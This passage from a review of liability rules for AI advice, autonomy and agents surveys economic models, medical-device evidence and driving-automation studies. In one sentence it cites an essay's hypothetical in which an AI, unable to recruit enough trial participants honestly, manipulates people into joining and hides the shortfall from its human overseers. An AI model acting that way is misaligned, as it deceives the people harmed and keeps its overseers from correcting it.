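*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models one developer and one user, who may overrate the AI's accuracy. The AI predicts whether circumstances are good or bad. The user can make an effort to learn whether a risky action would bring any benefit even in good circumstances, which the AI doesn't know. In the paper's medical example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor judges whether the patient would benefit from aggressive treatment.

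The user takes the risk if the prediction is favourable and she hasn't learned that taking it would be pointless. If the prediction is wrong, taking the risk causes harm H. Her effort to rule out pointless risks prevents some of that harm, but courts can't observe this effort, so the law can't make it part of due care.

Let a be the AI's true accuracy, ã the accuracy the user believes it has, v the chance that the risky action is useful in good circumstances, and s the user's share of the damages. Here a is simply the probability that the prediction is right. After a favourable prediction, she makes more effort until its marginal cost reaches

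s(1 − ã)(1 − v)H

Effort is at the best level when this equals (1 − a)(1 − v)H, which happens if she bears all the damages and judges the AI correctly. Her willingness to pay then also reflects the true value of greater accuracy, and the developer chooses the right level of accuracy. Full user liability is therefore ideal for an unbiased user in this model.

This differs from De Chiara and colleagues' finding because, in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the user's willingness to pay depends directly on the AI's accuracy. In effect, she can tell when the AI improves, although she may misjudge by how much.

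Suppose H is $1,000, v is 0.5 and the AI is right 90% of the time. Full effort would prevent $50 of expected harm after each favourable prediction. A fully liable user who thinks the AI is right 98% of the time believes full effort would prevent only $10, so she makes much less effort than she should.

The developer's investment is also distorted, because it can charge for an improvement only what the user thinks it is worth. Suppose an improvement costs $12 per use and prevents $20 of harm, but the user notices only a quarter of the benefit. If she bears all the damages, she will pay only $5 more, so the developer doesn't make the improvement. If the developer bears half, it saves $10 in damages and can charge her another $2.50. The total of $12.50 exceeds the $12 cost, so the improvement is worthwhile as long as her effort doesn't change.

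Users can also overestimate an improvement. Suppose an improvement costs the developer $16 and prevents $10 of harm, but the user thinks it prevents $20. If the user bears all the damages, she will pay up to $20 more for it, so the developer sells it even though it costs more than the harm it prevents. If the developer bears half the damages, it gains only $15 from the improvement, $5 in saved damages and $10 in extra revenue, so it doesn't make it. Obidzinski and Oytana describe both cases as the developer exploiting the user's bias, and making the developer bear part of the damages reduces what it can gain that way.

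A developer share can also affect the user's effort, though less directly. Paying a smaller share of the damages gives her less reason to make an effort. But if the developer responds by choosing a less accurate AI, and she notices, she will trust it less and try harder. In the $1,000 example, moving 10% of the damages to the developer cuts the apparent benefit of full effort from $10 to $9. If her estimate of the AI's accuracy also falls from 98% to 97%, the apparent benefit rises to $13.50. A small drop in trust has a large effect because she believed errors were so rare. This fits Obidzinski and Oytana's finding that the effect through effort is strongest when over-trust is large compared with the AI's true error rate.

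When users are too impressed by improvements, the AI is more accurate than its cost justifies. Giving the developer a share of liability then lowers accuracy, so both effects can help at once. When users notice too little of each improvement, the AI is not accurate enough and the two effects conflict. A developer share that raises accuracy reduces the user's effort further, while one that lowers accuracy may increase her effort but makes the accuracy problem worse.

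The conflict is probably more common with very good AI. Perceived accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a user who already rates the AI at 98% can't raise that rating much when the AI improves. Obidzinski and Oytana's result is therefore a reason to consider making the developer bear a share of the liability. The right size of that share depends on how users' beliefs change as the AI improves.

A minimum accuracy standard for developers would avoid some of these problems. The developer would be liable if the AI fell short of the standard, and the user would be liable otherwise. But Obidzinski and Oytana, like Guerra and colleagues, doubt that courts could judge a developer's investment well enough. A minimum standard also wouldn't help when developers already spend more on accuracy than it is worth.

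Some users have the opposite bias and trust AI too little. If they are fully liable, they make too much effort or may not buy a useful AI at all. Obidzinski and Oytana cite mixed evidence. Keding and Meissner found in 2021 that managers relied too heavily on AI advice, partly because they thought it came from a more structured process. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that child-protection workers changed their decisions when they had an algorithm's risk scores, but showed little sign of over-trust or aversion. Later sections cover measured over-reliance among drivers and doctors.

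Correcting users' beliefs directly would be simpler than adjusting liability to fit them, but a monopolist has little reason to tell customers that its AI is worse than they think. A competitor might tell them, since it gains when buyers think less of a rival's product. Making the developer share the damages could give it some reason to be candid, because better-informed users would make more effort and cause fewer accidents. But those users would also be willing to pay less for the AI, so the developer would have to weigh the lower price against the savings on damages.

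## How does liability change the autonomy and safety that developers build in?

The heating-firm owner can let her agent pay invoices unprompted only if the developer has built that option. The developer decides how accurate the agent is and how many situations it can handle without turning to a person. Liability affects the second decision by changing both what the developer expects to pay and what customers will pay for an agent that needs them less.

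### When more autonomy makes users less attentive

People struggle to stay alert when a system rarely needs their help. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) model a monopoly developer whose customers have this problem. One of their examples is a car that drives itself but sometimes needs the driver to take over. In the model, harm occurs only when the user has to step in, and it is worse when she isn't paying attention.

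Their numerical example compares three levels of autonomy:

| Autonomy | Chance the user must step in | Her cost of stepping in | Expected harm if she steps in | Development cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 40 | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 40 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy has the lowest total of the three, 25 + 0.2 × (40 + 30) = 39. When she steps in, a user of the highly autonomous system does three times as much harm as someone who does everything herself, but she steps in only a fifth of the time. Low autonomy causes the most harm, an average of 12 (0.6 × 20), compared with 10 for no AI and 6 for high autonomy. Its advantage over no AI is that it saves the user effort.

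In the general model, an inattentive user's action is a mixture of the right response, x, and a default response, d:

action = mx + (1 − m)d

Here m is her attention, from 0 to 1. The owner might assume by default that every boiler is the common model. If the harm per intervention grows with the square of the error, it is proportional to (1 − m)², so a fall in attention from 0.8 to 0.6 quadruples it. An upgrade that halved the number of interventions but caused this fall in attention would double the total harm. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that more autonomy generally reduces total harm, although this assumption fails between no autonomy and low autonomy in their own example.

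A quarter of the users in the example are naive, meaning that they don't know their attention lapses. They value the AI only for the effort it saves them, which is worth 16 at low autonomy (0.4 × 40) and 32 at high autonomy (0.8 × 40). If the developer charges those prices in order to sell to everyone, its profits are:

| Autonomy | Users pay for harm | Developer pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | −1 |
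| High | 7 | 1 |

When users are liable for harm, the developer earns more from low autonomy, because naive users don't pay more for the reduction in harm that high autonomy brings. When the developer is liable, preventing that harm saves it money, so it earns more from high autonomy, which is better for society.

But a liable developer can earn more by raising its price. The other 75% of users know their limits and would pay up to 42 for high autonomy, since they face a cost of 50 without the AI and 8 with it. Selling only to them earns the developer 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2, which is more than 1. Naive users then go without an AI that would have reduced the harm they cause.

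Obidzinski and Oytana's example ends there, but by the same arithmetic the developer has an even more profitable option. Users who know their limits would pay 26 for low autonomy, and selling it only to them earns 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5. A liable developer would therefore build the less autonomous product and sell it to three-quarters of users, at a total social cost of 44.5. If users were liable, everyone would buy the low-autonomy product and the cost would be 41. (The developer would have to charge 14 instead of 16, because users who know their limits expect to pay for the extra harm. It would earn 9, still more than the 7 from high autonomy.)

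Splitting the loss doesn't help with these numbers. High autonomy for everyone is more profitable than low autonomy for everyone only if the developer bears more than two-thirds of the harm. At that share, the developer earns less than 3 from selling to everyone, so it prefers the option that earns 5.5.

Liability leads to high autonomy for everyone if fewer than about 43% of users know their limits, because there are then too few of those users for developers to find it worthwhile to sell only to them. If exactly half know their limits, liability has this effect when developers bear 70% of it, but not when they bear all of it.

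This fits the general model, in which a developer that sells only to users who know their limits invests less in autonomy because it has fewer buyers to recover the cost from. The developer's share of the liability then doesn't affect the autonomy it chooses, because users subtract the damages they expect to pay from the price they will accept. Developer liability can also keep a product off the market if development costs are high.

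Obidzinski and Oytana expect competing developers to offer separate products to users who know the limits of their attention and to naive users. The first group would get an AI with the right amount of autonomy, and the second would get one with too little. A monopolist might also have a reason to teach customers about their own inattention, because customers who understand it will pay more for an AI that rarely needs supervision. By contrast, customers who over-trust an AI's accuracy would pay less if they were better informed.

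### When users can choose how attentive to be

In an extension of the model, users can make an effort to stay more attentive, but must do so before they know whether they will have to step in for the AI. The extension also assumes that all users know their limits. Obidzinski and Oytana find that users should then bear the whole loss and the developer none.

To see why, suppose the owner's agent answers 80% of customer messages and passes her the rest. Staying alert costs her $3 per incoming message and reduces the expected harm from each message she handles from $30 to $10. That saves $4 per incoming message (0.2 × $20), so staying alert is worth the cost. If she bears only half the damages, she saves only $2, which is less than the $3 cost, so she lets her attention slip.

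If the user bears all the damages, the developer also has the right incentives. The user will pay more for an agent that needs her less often or causes less harm, so the developer gains from any improvement worth its cost, as in Hay and Spier's market. She can probably judge an agent's autonomy better than its accuracy, because she notices every time it asks her for something. She is less likely to know how well she will respond after three uneventful weeks. Obidzinski and Oytana expect that if some users were naive and all users could affect how attentive they were, the best rule would have to balance the developer's investment against the users' effort.

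Some inattention is also sensible. If the agent in the example handled 90% of messages, staying alert would prevent only $2 of harm per message, less than the $3 it costs.

### When the worst accidents cost more than any firm can pay

In Chen and Hua's (2024) model in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, both the AI and its user can cause accidents. The AI could also cause harm so large that making anyone pay for all of it is impractical. They find that developers may then build in too much autonomy, and that courts can reduce that autonomy by making developers pay more than the actual loss in ordinary accidents.

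An invented example shows how this could work. A payment agent sometimes sends one invoice to the wrong company, and there is a very small chance that a flaw shared by every copy of it empties thousands of accounts at once. The developer can pay for every ordinary error, but its assets would cover only a fifth of the extreme harm. It charges users the full benefit they receive. The figures are in dollars per task:

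| Autonomy | Benefit | Expected ordinary harm | Expected extreme harm | Net value | Developer keeps: actual damages | Developer keeps: 1.8 times damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 60 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| High | 80 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Medium autonomy has the higher net value. A developer that pays only actual damages chooses high autonomy, because it receives the whole extra benefit of 20 and pays for only a fifth of the extra extreme harm. If courts multiply damages for ordinary errors by 1.8, the developer's payments match the total expected harm and it chooses medium autonomy. The extra damages make up for the extreme harm it cannot pay for. The match is exact because I set ordinary and extreme harm equal at each level of autonomy, which would not be true of real risks.

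Chen and Hua find that higher damages can benefit society even when they reduce spending on research and development. In the same example, a research project costs $11 per task and cuts both kinds of harm by 40%. When damages equal the loss, the developer chooses high autonomy and funds the project because it saves $12 in damages, and the net value is 39. When damages are 1.8 times the loss, the developer chooses medium autonomy and drops the project, which would save only $8 at that level. The net value still rises to 40, because a less autonomous agent leaves less harm for research to prevent.

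The approach works less well for research that reduces only the extreme risk. At medium autonomy, a project costing $2 might cut the expected extreme harm from $10 to $6. The developer would save 80 cents, however much it paid for ordinary errors, so it wouldn't fund the project. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research targets extreme risk, and that regulations limiting the risk can be more efficient.

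Hua (2024) noted that the best damages for AI and for human users differ even when the losses are identical. In Hua's example, a bookkeeper who sends $1,000 to the wrong company should pay $1,000, but the developer of an agent that makes the same mistake should pay $1,800, because only the agent's mistakes come with a risk of emptying thousands of accounts.

An essay in the magazine Noema proposes a more selective version, which would add punitive damages when an AI causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. In one of the essay's examples, an AI can't honestly recruit enough people for a risky drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining instead of telling its human overseers about the shortfall. The award would depend on how close the accident came to a catastrophe, so a developer could reduce it through research on reducing extreme risks. But a court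 would have to put a monetary value on a catastrophe that didn't happen.

### Too little autonomy or too much

Liability leads the developer to add autonomy in Obidzinski and Oytana's table of profits, but to remove some in Chen and Hua's model. The results differ because extra autonomy reduces harm that neither the developer nor its customers take into account in the first case, and increases such harm in the second. In the car example, moving from low to high autonomy cuts expected harm from 12 to 6, and naive users won't pay for that reduction. In the payment example, moving from medium to high autonomy raises expected extreme harm from 10 to 25, and the developer pays for only a fifth of the increase.

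Liability can lead a developer to give the same agent more autonomy on some tasks and less on others, if the developer sets autonomy separately for each kind of task. The heating firm's agent may book appointments more reliably than a distracted owner who steps in now and then, which would give a liable developer a reason to let it book more of them alone. For advice about gas, liability could instead give the developer a reason to require the owner's confirmation. If the developer offers only one setting for all tasks, a limit that prevents dangerous advice will also make the owner confirm harmless appointments.

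### When greater autonomy changes who pays

Autonomy can also move an accident from one liability rule to another. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, study a monopolist developer that makes robots with an autonomous mode and a human-driven mode. The developer's investment determines the share of situations in which the robot can run autonomously. In those situations, the developer maintains the robot and may be liable for accidents, while in all others the user controls it, takes precautions and may be liable. For an AI agent, maintenance might mean software updates, and the human-driven mode might mean the user decides on each action.

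Both parties take the right amount of care under either strict liability or negligence, as in the unilateral model. The rules still affect how much the developer invests in autonomy, because they determine who pays for the harm that remains after due care. The developer invests until

Q × [(1 − v) + (C_user − C_dev)] = marginal cost of development

Q is the share of potential users who buy. The autonomous mode is worth 1 to everyone, and v is what the human-driven mode is worth to the buyer who values it least. C_user is what a user spends on care and damages in the human-driven mode, and C_dev is what the developer spends on maintenance and damages in the autonomous mode. The developer therefore invests more if it has more buyers, or if the autonomous mode saves the user and developer more in accident costs.

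Langlais and Li give no numerical example, but their equations can produce one. Let the autonomous mode be worth $100 to every user, and let the value of the human-driven mode be spread evenly between $0 and $100. The human-driven mode requires $20 of care and leaves $40 of expected harm, while the autonomous mode requires $10 of maintenance and leaves $20. Development costs $100a² per potential user. The results are:

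| Rule for users | Rule for developer | Accident costs the parties save in autonomous mode | Situations handled autonomously | Potential users who buy | Net value per potential user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | 30 | 6% | 22% | 6.60 |
| Strict liability | Negligence | 50 | 9% | 25% | 6.90 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | −10 | 7% | 43% | 9.00 |
| Negligence | Negligence | 10 | 13% | 47% | 9.30 |

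In the best possible outcome, the agent handles 15% of situations autonomously, 52% of potential users buy it, and the net value is $9.40. The developer underinvests under all four combinations.

Running the agent autonomously cuts the true cost of accidents from $60 to $30. When both parties are strictly liable, they save exactly that $30. The developer still invests too little because, at its monopoly price, it sells to fewer than half of the people who should buy and so has fewer customers from whom to recover its investment.

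Langlais and Li describe the current legal framework as negligence for users and strict liability for the developer. Under these rules, greater autonomy costs the user and developer more together, even though it is safer. In the human-driven mode, a careful user pays only for her $20 of care, and the victims bear the remaining $40 of harm. In the autonomous mode, the developer pays $30. The developer still invests something in autonomy because users value the autonomous mode more.

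The residual rule that Guerra and colleagues propose would remove this penalty. If the user had been careful, the developer would pay for the remaining harm in both modes, so the parties would again save $30. But in this example, sales and investment would be as low as in the table's first row. The developer would charge about $60 instead of about $23, because the price would include the damages that users pay themselves when they are strictly liable.

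In this example, a negligence rule for both parties comes closest to the best outcome. It lets them ignore some of the harm, which makes the robot cheaper and partly offsets the monopoly price, as in Polinsky and Rogerson's model. As a result, outsiders bear about $17.50 of uncompensated harm per potential user, which the net value already subtracts. Competition would lower the price without leaving outsiders uncompensated, so the example is a weak argument for negligence in a market with several developers.

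Langlais and Li prove that replacing strict liability with negligence for the developer increases both sales and investment, whichever rule applies to users. Strict liability for users reduces sales and investment when few people buy robots, but increases both when the market is large enough.

Developers are most likely to overinvest when users are strictly liable and developers are liable only for negligence. In the example, switching to the autonomous mode then saves the parties $50 but reduces the true cost of accidents by only $30. The other $20 is harm that users would have had to pay for but a careful developer does not. Langlais and Li show that the developer overinvests under these rules if it also sells more robots than would be best. It always overinvests if a regulator fixes sales at the best level and the developer can charge each customer the most that customer would pay. If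 both parties are strictly liable, the same regulation and pricing lead to the right level of investment.

Few markets have that kind of regulation and pricing. In the published version, Langlais and Li (2025) conclude that the ranking of the rules depends on market size, but that strict liability throughout is never best for sales and autonomy. It could still be best for society, since more sales and more autonomy can also mean more uncompensated harm.

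### Whether developers look for risks before launch

All of these models assume that the developer knows how dangerous its product is. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask whether the firm or a regulator should find out. A firm has limited resources, so investigating harm makes its product less likely to succeed. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. It can then fine the firm, if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product. The model has no lawsuits, but a fine that depends on proven harm affects a firm in much the same way as damages.

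Suppose a firm spends a share p of its resources on investigating whether its product is harmful. It learns the harm with probability p, in which case the finding becomes public, and it produces a successful product worth $100 million with probability 1 − p. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, the firm does not investigate, because proof of harm could only lead to a fine.

If the regulator bans such products, the firm must reveal the harm to sell them. If the fine then takes the whole $100 million, the firm has no reason to investigate. If the fine is $60 million and the regulator allows the product once it knows the harm, the firm expects to earn p(1 − p) × $40 million. Its expected earnings are highest, at $10 million, when it spends half of its resources on investigation.

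Figueroa and colleagues find that the fines, bans and budgets that lead a regulator to make efficient decisions after launch leave firms with no reason to investigate beforehand. To encourage early investigation, a government might have to limit fines when the expected harm is large, or allow bans without proof when it is small. This is hard to combine with Chen and Hua's remedy, which is to make developers pay more than the actual loss. That remedy discourages excessive autonomy, but it could also make finding proof of a risk more expensive for a developer.

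They argue that firms should do most of the investigating when it barely slows innovation but would be costly for regulators, and they put digital platforms in that category. For advanced AI, safety research may compete more directly with product development. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never provided that share, and later disbanded the team. They also cite a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research into responsible AI. Neither fact shows how liability would have changed what these companies did.

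In their model, each competing firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because it might lose the market to a faster rival, but the firms together may still be more likely to discover a harm. The model mainly concerns products, such as asbestos, that are hard to modify once someone has identified the harm. An agent's developer can often fix a problem with an update, so a late discovery does less damage, at least if the first accidents are small.

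### Evidence from medical devices

Liability might lead firms to make products safer or to stop making them. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) discuss how tort liability could affect AI innovation. They have also studied how medical device innovation responded to changes in risk.

Their study of implants examines a sharp rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients harmed by the implants sued the much larger chemical company that had supplied the material. Some big suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. The study compared implants with other medical devices before and after the change and found a large fall in implant patents. The suppliers' liability had held back innovation by their customers, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change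 significantly.

A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model could react similarly. If a small customer uses the model to build an agent that gives gas-safety advice, the company may earn little from the sale and still face a claim for a burnt building. Refusing such customers might be its cheapest response. But the company can reduce the risk in more ways than a polymer supplier could, by changing the model, restricting what it does and sometimes seeing how customers use it. It also has more reason to stay in the market and make agents safer, because agents are a much larger part of its business than implants were for the chemical companies.

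The study of imaging equipment found the opposite response. After extensive news coverage of CT scanner accidents that gave patients too much radiation, patents and product approvals for technologies that reduce this risk rose relative to those for other devices. The cause was a change in how people saw the danger, not a new liability rule. Hospitals could measure the radiation dose and choose safer scanners. The heating-firm owner can't easily measure how often an agent will pay the wrong company, so bad publicity alone may do less to make agents safer.

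Patents also wouldn't reflect much of what an AI developer might do in response to liability. For example, the developer could keep selling the same agent but require approval for every payment, which would need no new invention.

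## What has vehicle automation shown?

In the models, a liable user monitors an AI whenever monitoring costs less than the damages it avoids. Cars are a good test of this because researchers have filmed people supervising automation for weeks at a time, and a jury has divided the blame for a fatal crash. The driver corresponds to the user and the carmaker to the developer.

Engineers grade driving automation by what the driver still has to do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), an American research group, describes the main levels. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay in control throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving until it alerts the driver to take over. At Level 4, drivers can ignore the road wherever the system works, and at Level 5 it works everywhere. Because the levels describe the driver's role, a carmaker can sell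 a very capable system as Level 2 and require constant supervision.

### Three ways to divide the job

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems. The driver has to watch the road and is responsible for crashes, although victims can also sue Tesla over a defect.

Mercedes offered different terms with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system launched in Germany in 2022 and later brought to California and Nevada. On certain motorways and at limited speeds, drivers could watch a film until the car alerted them to take over, and then had ten seconds to respond. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving, if drivers had met their remaining duties. Victims in Germany can still claim from the car's owner and insurer, so the promise mainly affects who pays in the end. The promise resembles the conditional rule for AI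 advice, but the user's duty is easier to perform and to prove, because responding to an alarm takes much less vigilance than spotting a danger unprompted.

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driving seat. Waymo has operated in Phoenix since 2019, according to Liang, Qian and colleagues in *The Effects of Risk Preferences on Consumers’ Reference-Dependent Choices for Autonomous Vehicles*. A passenger can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, so a crash is close to a unilateral accident, in which only the developer can reduce the risk. Making passengers liable would not make any ride safer, but it might lead them to take fewer rides.

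A carmaker that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 takes on damages that its customers used to bear. Suppose a system causes $300 of expected harm per car each year. Drivers and their insurers pay most of that if the system is sold as Level 2. To sell it as Level 3, the carmaker has to earn at least $300 more per car each year, which it can do only if customers value being free to look away. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, call this kind of influence the technology-selection effect of liability rules. This effect could keep a capable system at Level 2 even if people supervise it poorly.

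### What drivers do when they have to keep watching

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). The researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system whose manual repeatedly tells drivers that they remain responsible. Cameras recorded the share of time drivers spent on tasks that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

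| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with the automation than without it, but by the end they were more distracted. Group C spent about a third of its automated driving time on other tasks from the start. Drivers in group A also took both hands off the wheel more over time, from 0.5% to 6.2% of their time using Pilot Assist, while those in group B almost never did.

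The percentages are less certain than they look. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour of motorway driving in total and group B for only about 36 minutes, so one driver eating breakfast could noticeably change group B's percentage. Group C used it for almost 26 hours over the month, but its training had emphasised the system's benefits, and its cars had newer software. In the statistical analysis of the final two weeks, only group B was clearly more distracted overall with Pilot Assist than without it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. That finding came from an earlier analysis of group A's data, so it doesn't independently confirm the newer results.

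A second study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), looked at how drivers adapt to a car that warns them when they stop paying attention. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot in these cars measured attention by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for too long, it displayed a message, then beeped, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

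Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 alerts. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of alerts that ended at the first message rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that escalated beyond that message fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before its alerts escalated.

Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended in the fourth week than in the first, though they still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on when alerted. In the video around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on things unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

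The harshest penalty, a lockout, probably did some good. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. But drivers learned to satisfy the sensor, much as Shavell's doctor orders a test that a court can verify. On 126 occasions they silenced an alert with a knee or another body part. The sensor also failed to detect hands that were on the wheel. In about half of the first-stage alerts where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the alert began.

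Mueller and colleagues coded only the seconds around each alert, so they could not measure how attention changed over whole trips. Their drivers were also new to both the car and Autopilot. But experience alone doesn't seem to stop drivers from relying on these systems too much. In the survey *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, 53% of people with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating it as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three are Level 2 systems. Different people buy these cars, so design may not explain the whole gap between the brands.

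Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They followed drivers for six to eight weeks and found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting compared with a control condition. This offers some reassurance about drowsiness, but alert drivers may still look at their phones.

### Whether drivers can take over in time

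Watching the road helps only if the driver can act on what she sees. When the Tesla drivers had their hands off the wheel at the start of an alert, they took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back. A car at 62 mph travels about 72 metres in that time, and the driver still has to carry out a safe manoeuvre after touching the wheel.

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) recorded 304 simulated takeovers by 104 people. Those who had been doing something else reacted more slowly when the car signalled them to take over. People who had switched control before were less likely to react dangerously slowly. Experience may therefore improve takeovers even while it makes drivers pay less attention between them.

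*When Context Dominates* (2026), a simulated-driving experiment, found that the type of hazard affected how people steered and braked much more than whether they had been doing another task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable responses than crash scenes did. The other task changed drivers' reported workload and brain activity but had little effect on how they controlled the car. The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, since a driver can react late and still steer competently.

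The same experiment suggests that a driver with nothing else to do may become passive, so taking away her phone would not necessarily restore her attention. In a driving-simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

### Whether liability keeps drivers watching

Every driver in the Volvo and Tesla studies remained responsible for the car, yet many stopped monitoring it properly, so responsibility doesn't guarantee attention. The studies can't rule out that it increases attention, because they had no comparison group whose crashes the carmaker would pay for, and such a group might have watched the road even less. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving two groups the same car, telling one that the carmaker pays for crashes, and filming both.

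Liability probably has only a modest effect on how closely drivers watch the road. A driver who looks away already risks her life, and if that doesn't stop her, the threat of a lawsuit may not either. Her insurer would also pay most of the damages. Suppose one minute on the phone raises the chance of a $100,000 claim by one in a million. The expected damages are ten cents, and an insured driver would bear only a small part of that, through future premiums. A lockout, by contrast, takes the automation away immediately and for the rest of the trip, so drivers could learn from it within a month.

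In the studies that do vary liability, people say what they would buy. Liang and colleagues gave 910 people in five Chinese cities a series of choices between conventional cars, private driverless cars and shared ones. The driverless cars differed in whether the user was liable for crashes. On average, respondents would pay 28,880 yuan (about $4,500) more for a private driverless car that freed them from liability. That is 19% of the price of a mid-range conventional car in the study, and close to the 30,710 yuan they would pay for better data privacy.

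Respondents' answers also imply that they valued freedom from liability as highly as saving about 8,000 yuan a year in running costs. Most insured drivers probably expect to pay far less than that in damages, so respondents may have been thinking of prosecution, lost time and guilt as well. In the ideal market that Hay and Spier describe, buyers would pay extra only for the damages they expect to avoid.

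*The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution* (Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,524 people in China. Respondents said how they would divide liability for a fatal crash that a distracted driver and a faulty car had caused together. They were then told how the authorities had divided it, with the division assigned at random. People became less willing to buy an automated car if the authorities put more liability on the driver than respondents thought right. Putting less on the driver made no significant difference.

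This evidence is slightly weaker than the random assignment suggests, because whether someone received more driver liability than they preferred depended partly on their preference, and people who would blame the manufacturer may feel differently about automated cars than others do. Still, the result fits the prediction that user liability reduces the activity level, which here is the number of people who buy automated cars.

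A consumer survey reported by the trade magazine The Shop supports the same conclusion. If the driver were liable, 35% of respondents said they would not buy a car with self-driving features, and 41% said they would rarely or never use such features on a car that already had them. Another 20% said liability would not affect whether they bought one. The percentages are only a rough guide because people's answers about hypothetical cars often differ from what they do when buying one.

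The closest thing to evidence on how liability affects monitoring comes from the same survey. In it, 49% of respondents said they would feel more stressed using the features if they were liable, and 13% said they would feel less stressed. Nervous drivers may well watch more closely, but many of the Volvo drivers ate at the wheel even though they were responsible too.

### How people and juries divide the blame

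In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues tested how people judge a human and a machine that share control of a car. In one experiment, 779 Americans read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. In some cases a human drove with a machine as backup, and in others the roles were reversed. Sometimes the backup wrongly steered the car off the main driver's safe course. Sometimes both were at fault, because the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it.

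In an experiment by Awad and colleagues, when only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, people blamed the one that had. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries who assigned blame this way would not hold carmakers responsible enough for faults in cars that humans supervise. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports another experiment, in which people put most of the blame on the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

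In the invoice example, courts sometimes blamed careful users by mistake, which helped make the developer's share of the loss too small for it to invest in safety. These experiments suggest that this mistake could be common where a person is nominally in charge.

A real jury's verdict partly fit the pattern. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible, and Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) gives the driver's share as 67%.

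Tesla owes much more than its share of the loss. Insurance Journal (2026) puts the compensatory damages at $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate of Benavides. The jury added punitive damages of $200 million. If the $42.6 million in compensatory damages is 33% of the loss, the whole loss was about $129 million, and Tesla owes $242.6 million, almost 1.9 times that. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

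The punitive award greatly affects incentives. A developer that pays a third of every loss stops investing in safety once the next dollar would prevent less than three dollars of harm. One that expects to pay 1.9 times the loss would keep spending well after another dollar of safety prevents less than a dollar of harm. The exception is when the extra damages stand in for harm it would otherwise never pay for, as in Chen and Hua's model. Punitive damages, however, are meant to punish bad conduct, not to make up for unpaid harm. Tesla also can't expect to pay this much after every crash. In 2023, California state juries found for Tesla in two Autopilot cases, one over a fatal crash. The Benavides verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash.

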